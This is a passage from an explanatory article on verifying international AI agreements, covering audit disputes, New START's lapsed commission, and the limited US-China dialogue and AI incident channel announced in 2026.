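The inspected state's secrets are also at greater risk than they would be with a private auditor, because the inspectors work for a hostile government. The sealed auditing environment and the warhead covers are both meant to reduce this risk.

When a certifier refuses a certificate, the usual penalty is that the other side stops complying. That can deter cheating, but it is a poor response to a rounding error or a broken tap. New START had a joint commission where the two sides could discuss disputes, but it could not impose a decision. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and the United States responded by withholding data. If the third set of computers in Cankaya's auditing environment came from a neutral country, the two sides would at least have some neutral evidence to use in a dispute.

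### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China are at a much earlier stage. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both. Neither government announced inspections, an exchange of chip inventories or any other method of verification.

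In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from Russian state media. He also said each side would be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. The two governments could do both without letting each other check their claims.

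Even the incident channel needs more work. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on, and would probably need technical staff to do this. Those staff could later help with a verification agreement, where somebody would have to explain a failed audit to the other side before it led to an accusation.

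China's position leaves room for an international body. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the AI dialogue with the US an "important pathway" and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He was speaking about governance in general and did not propose inspectors. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.
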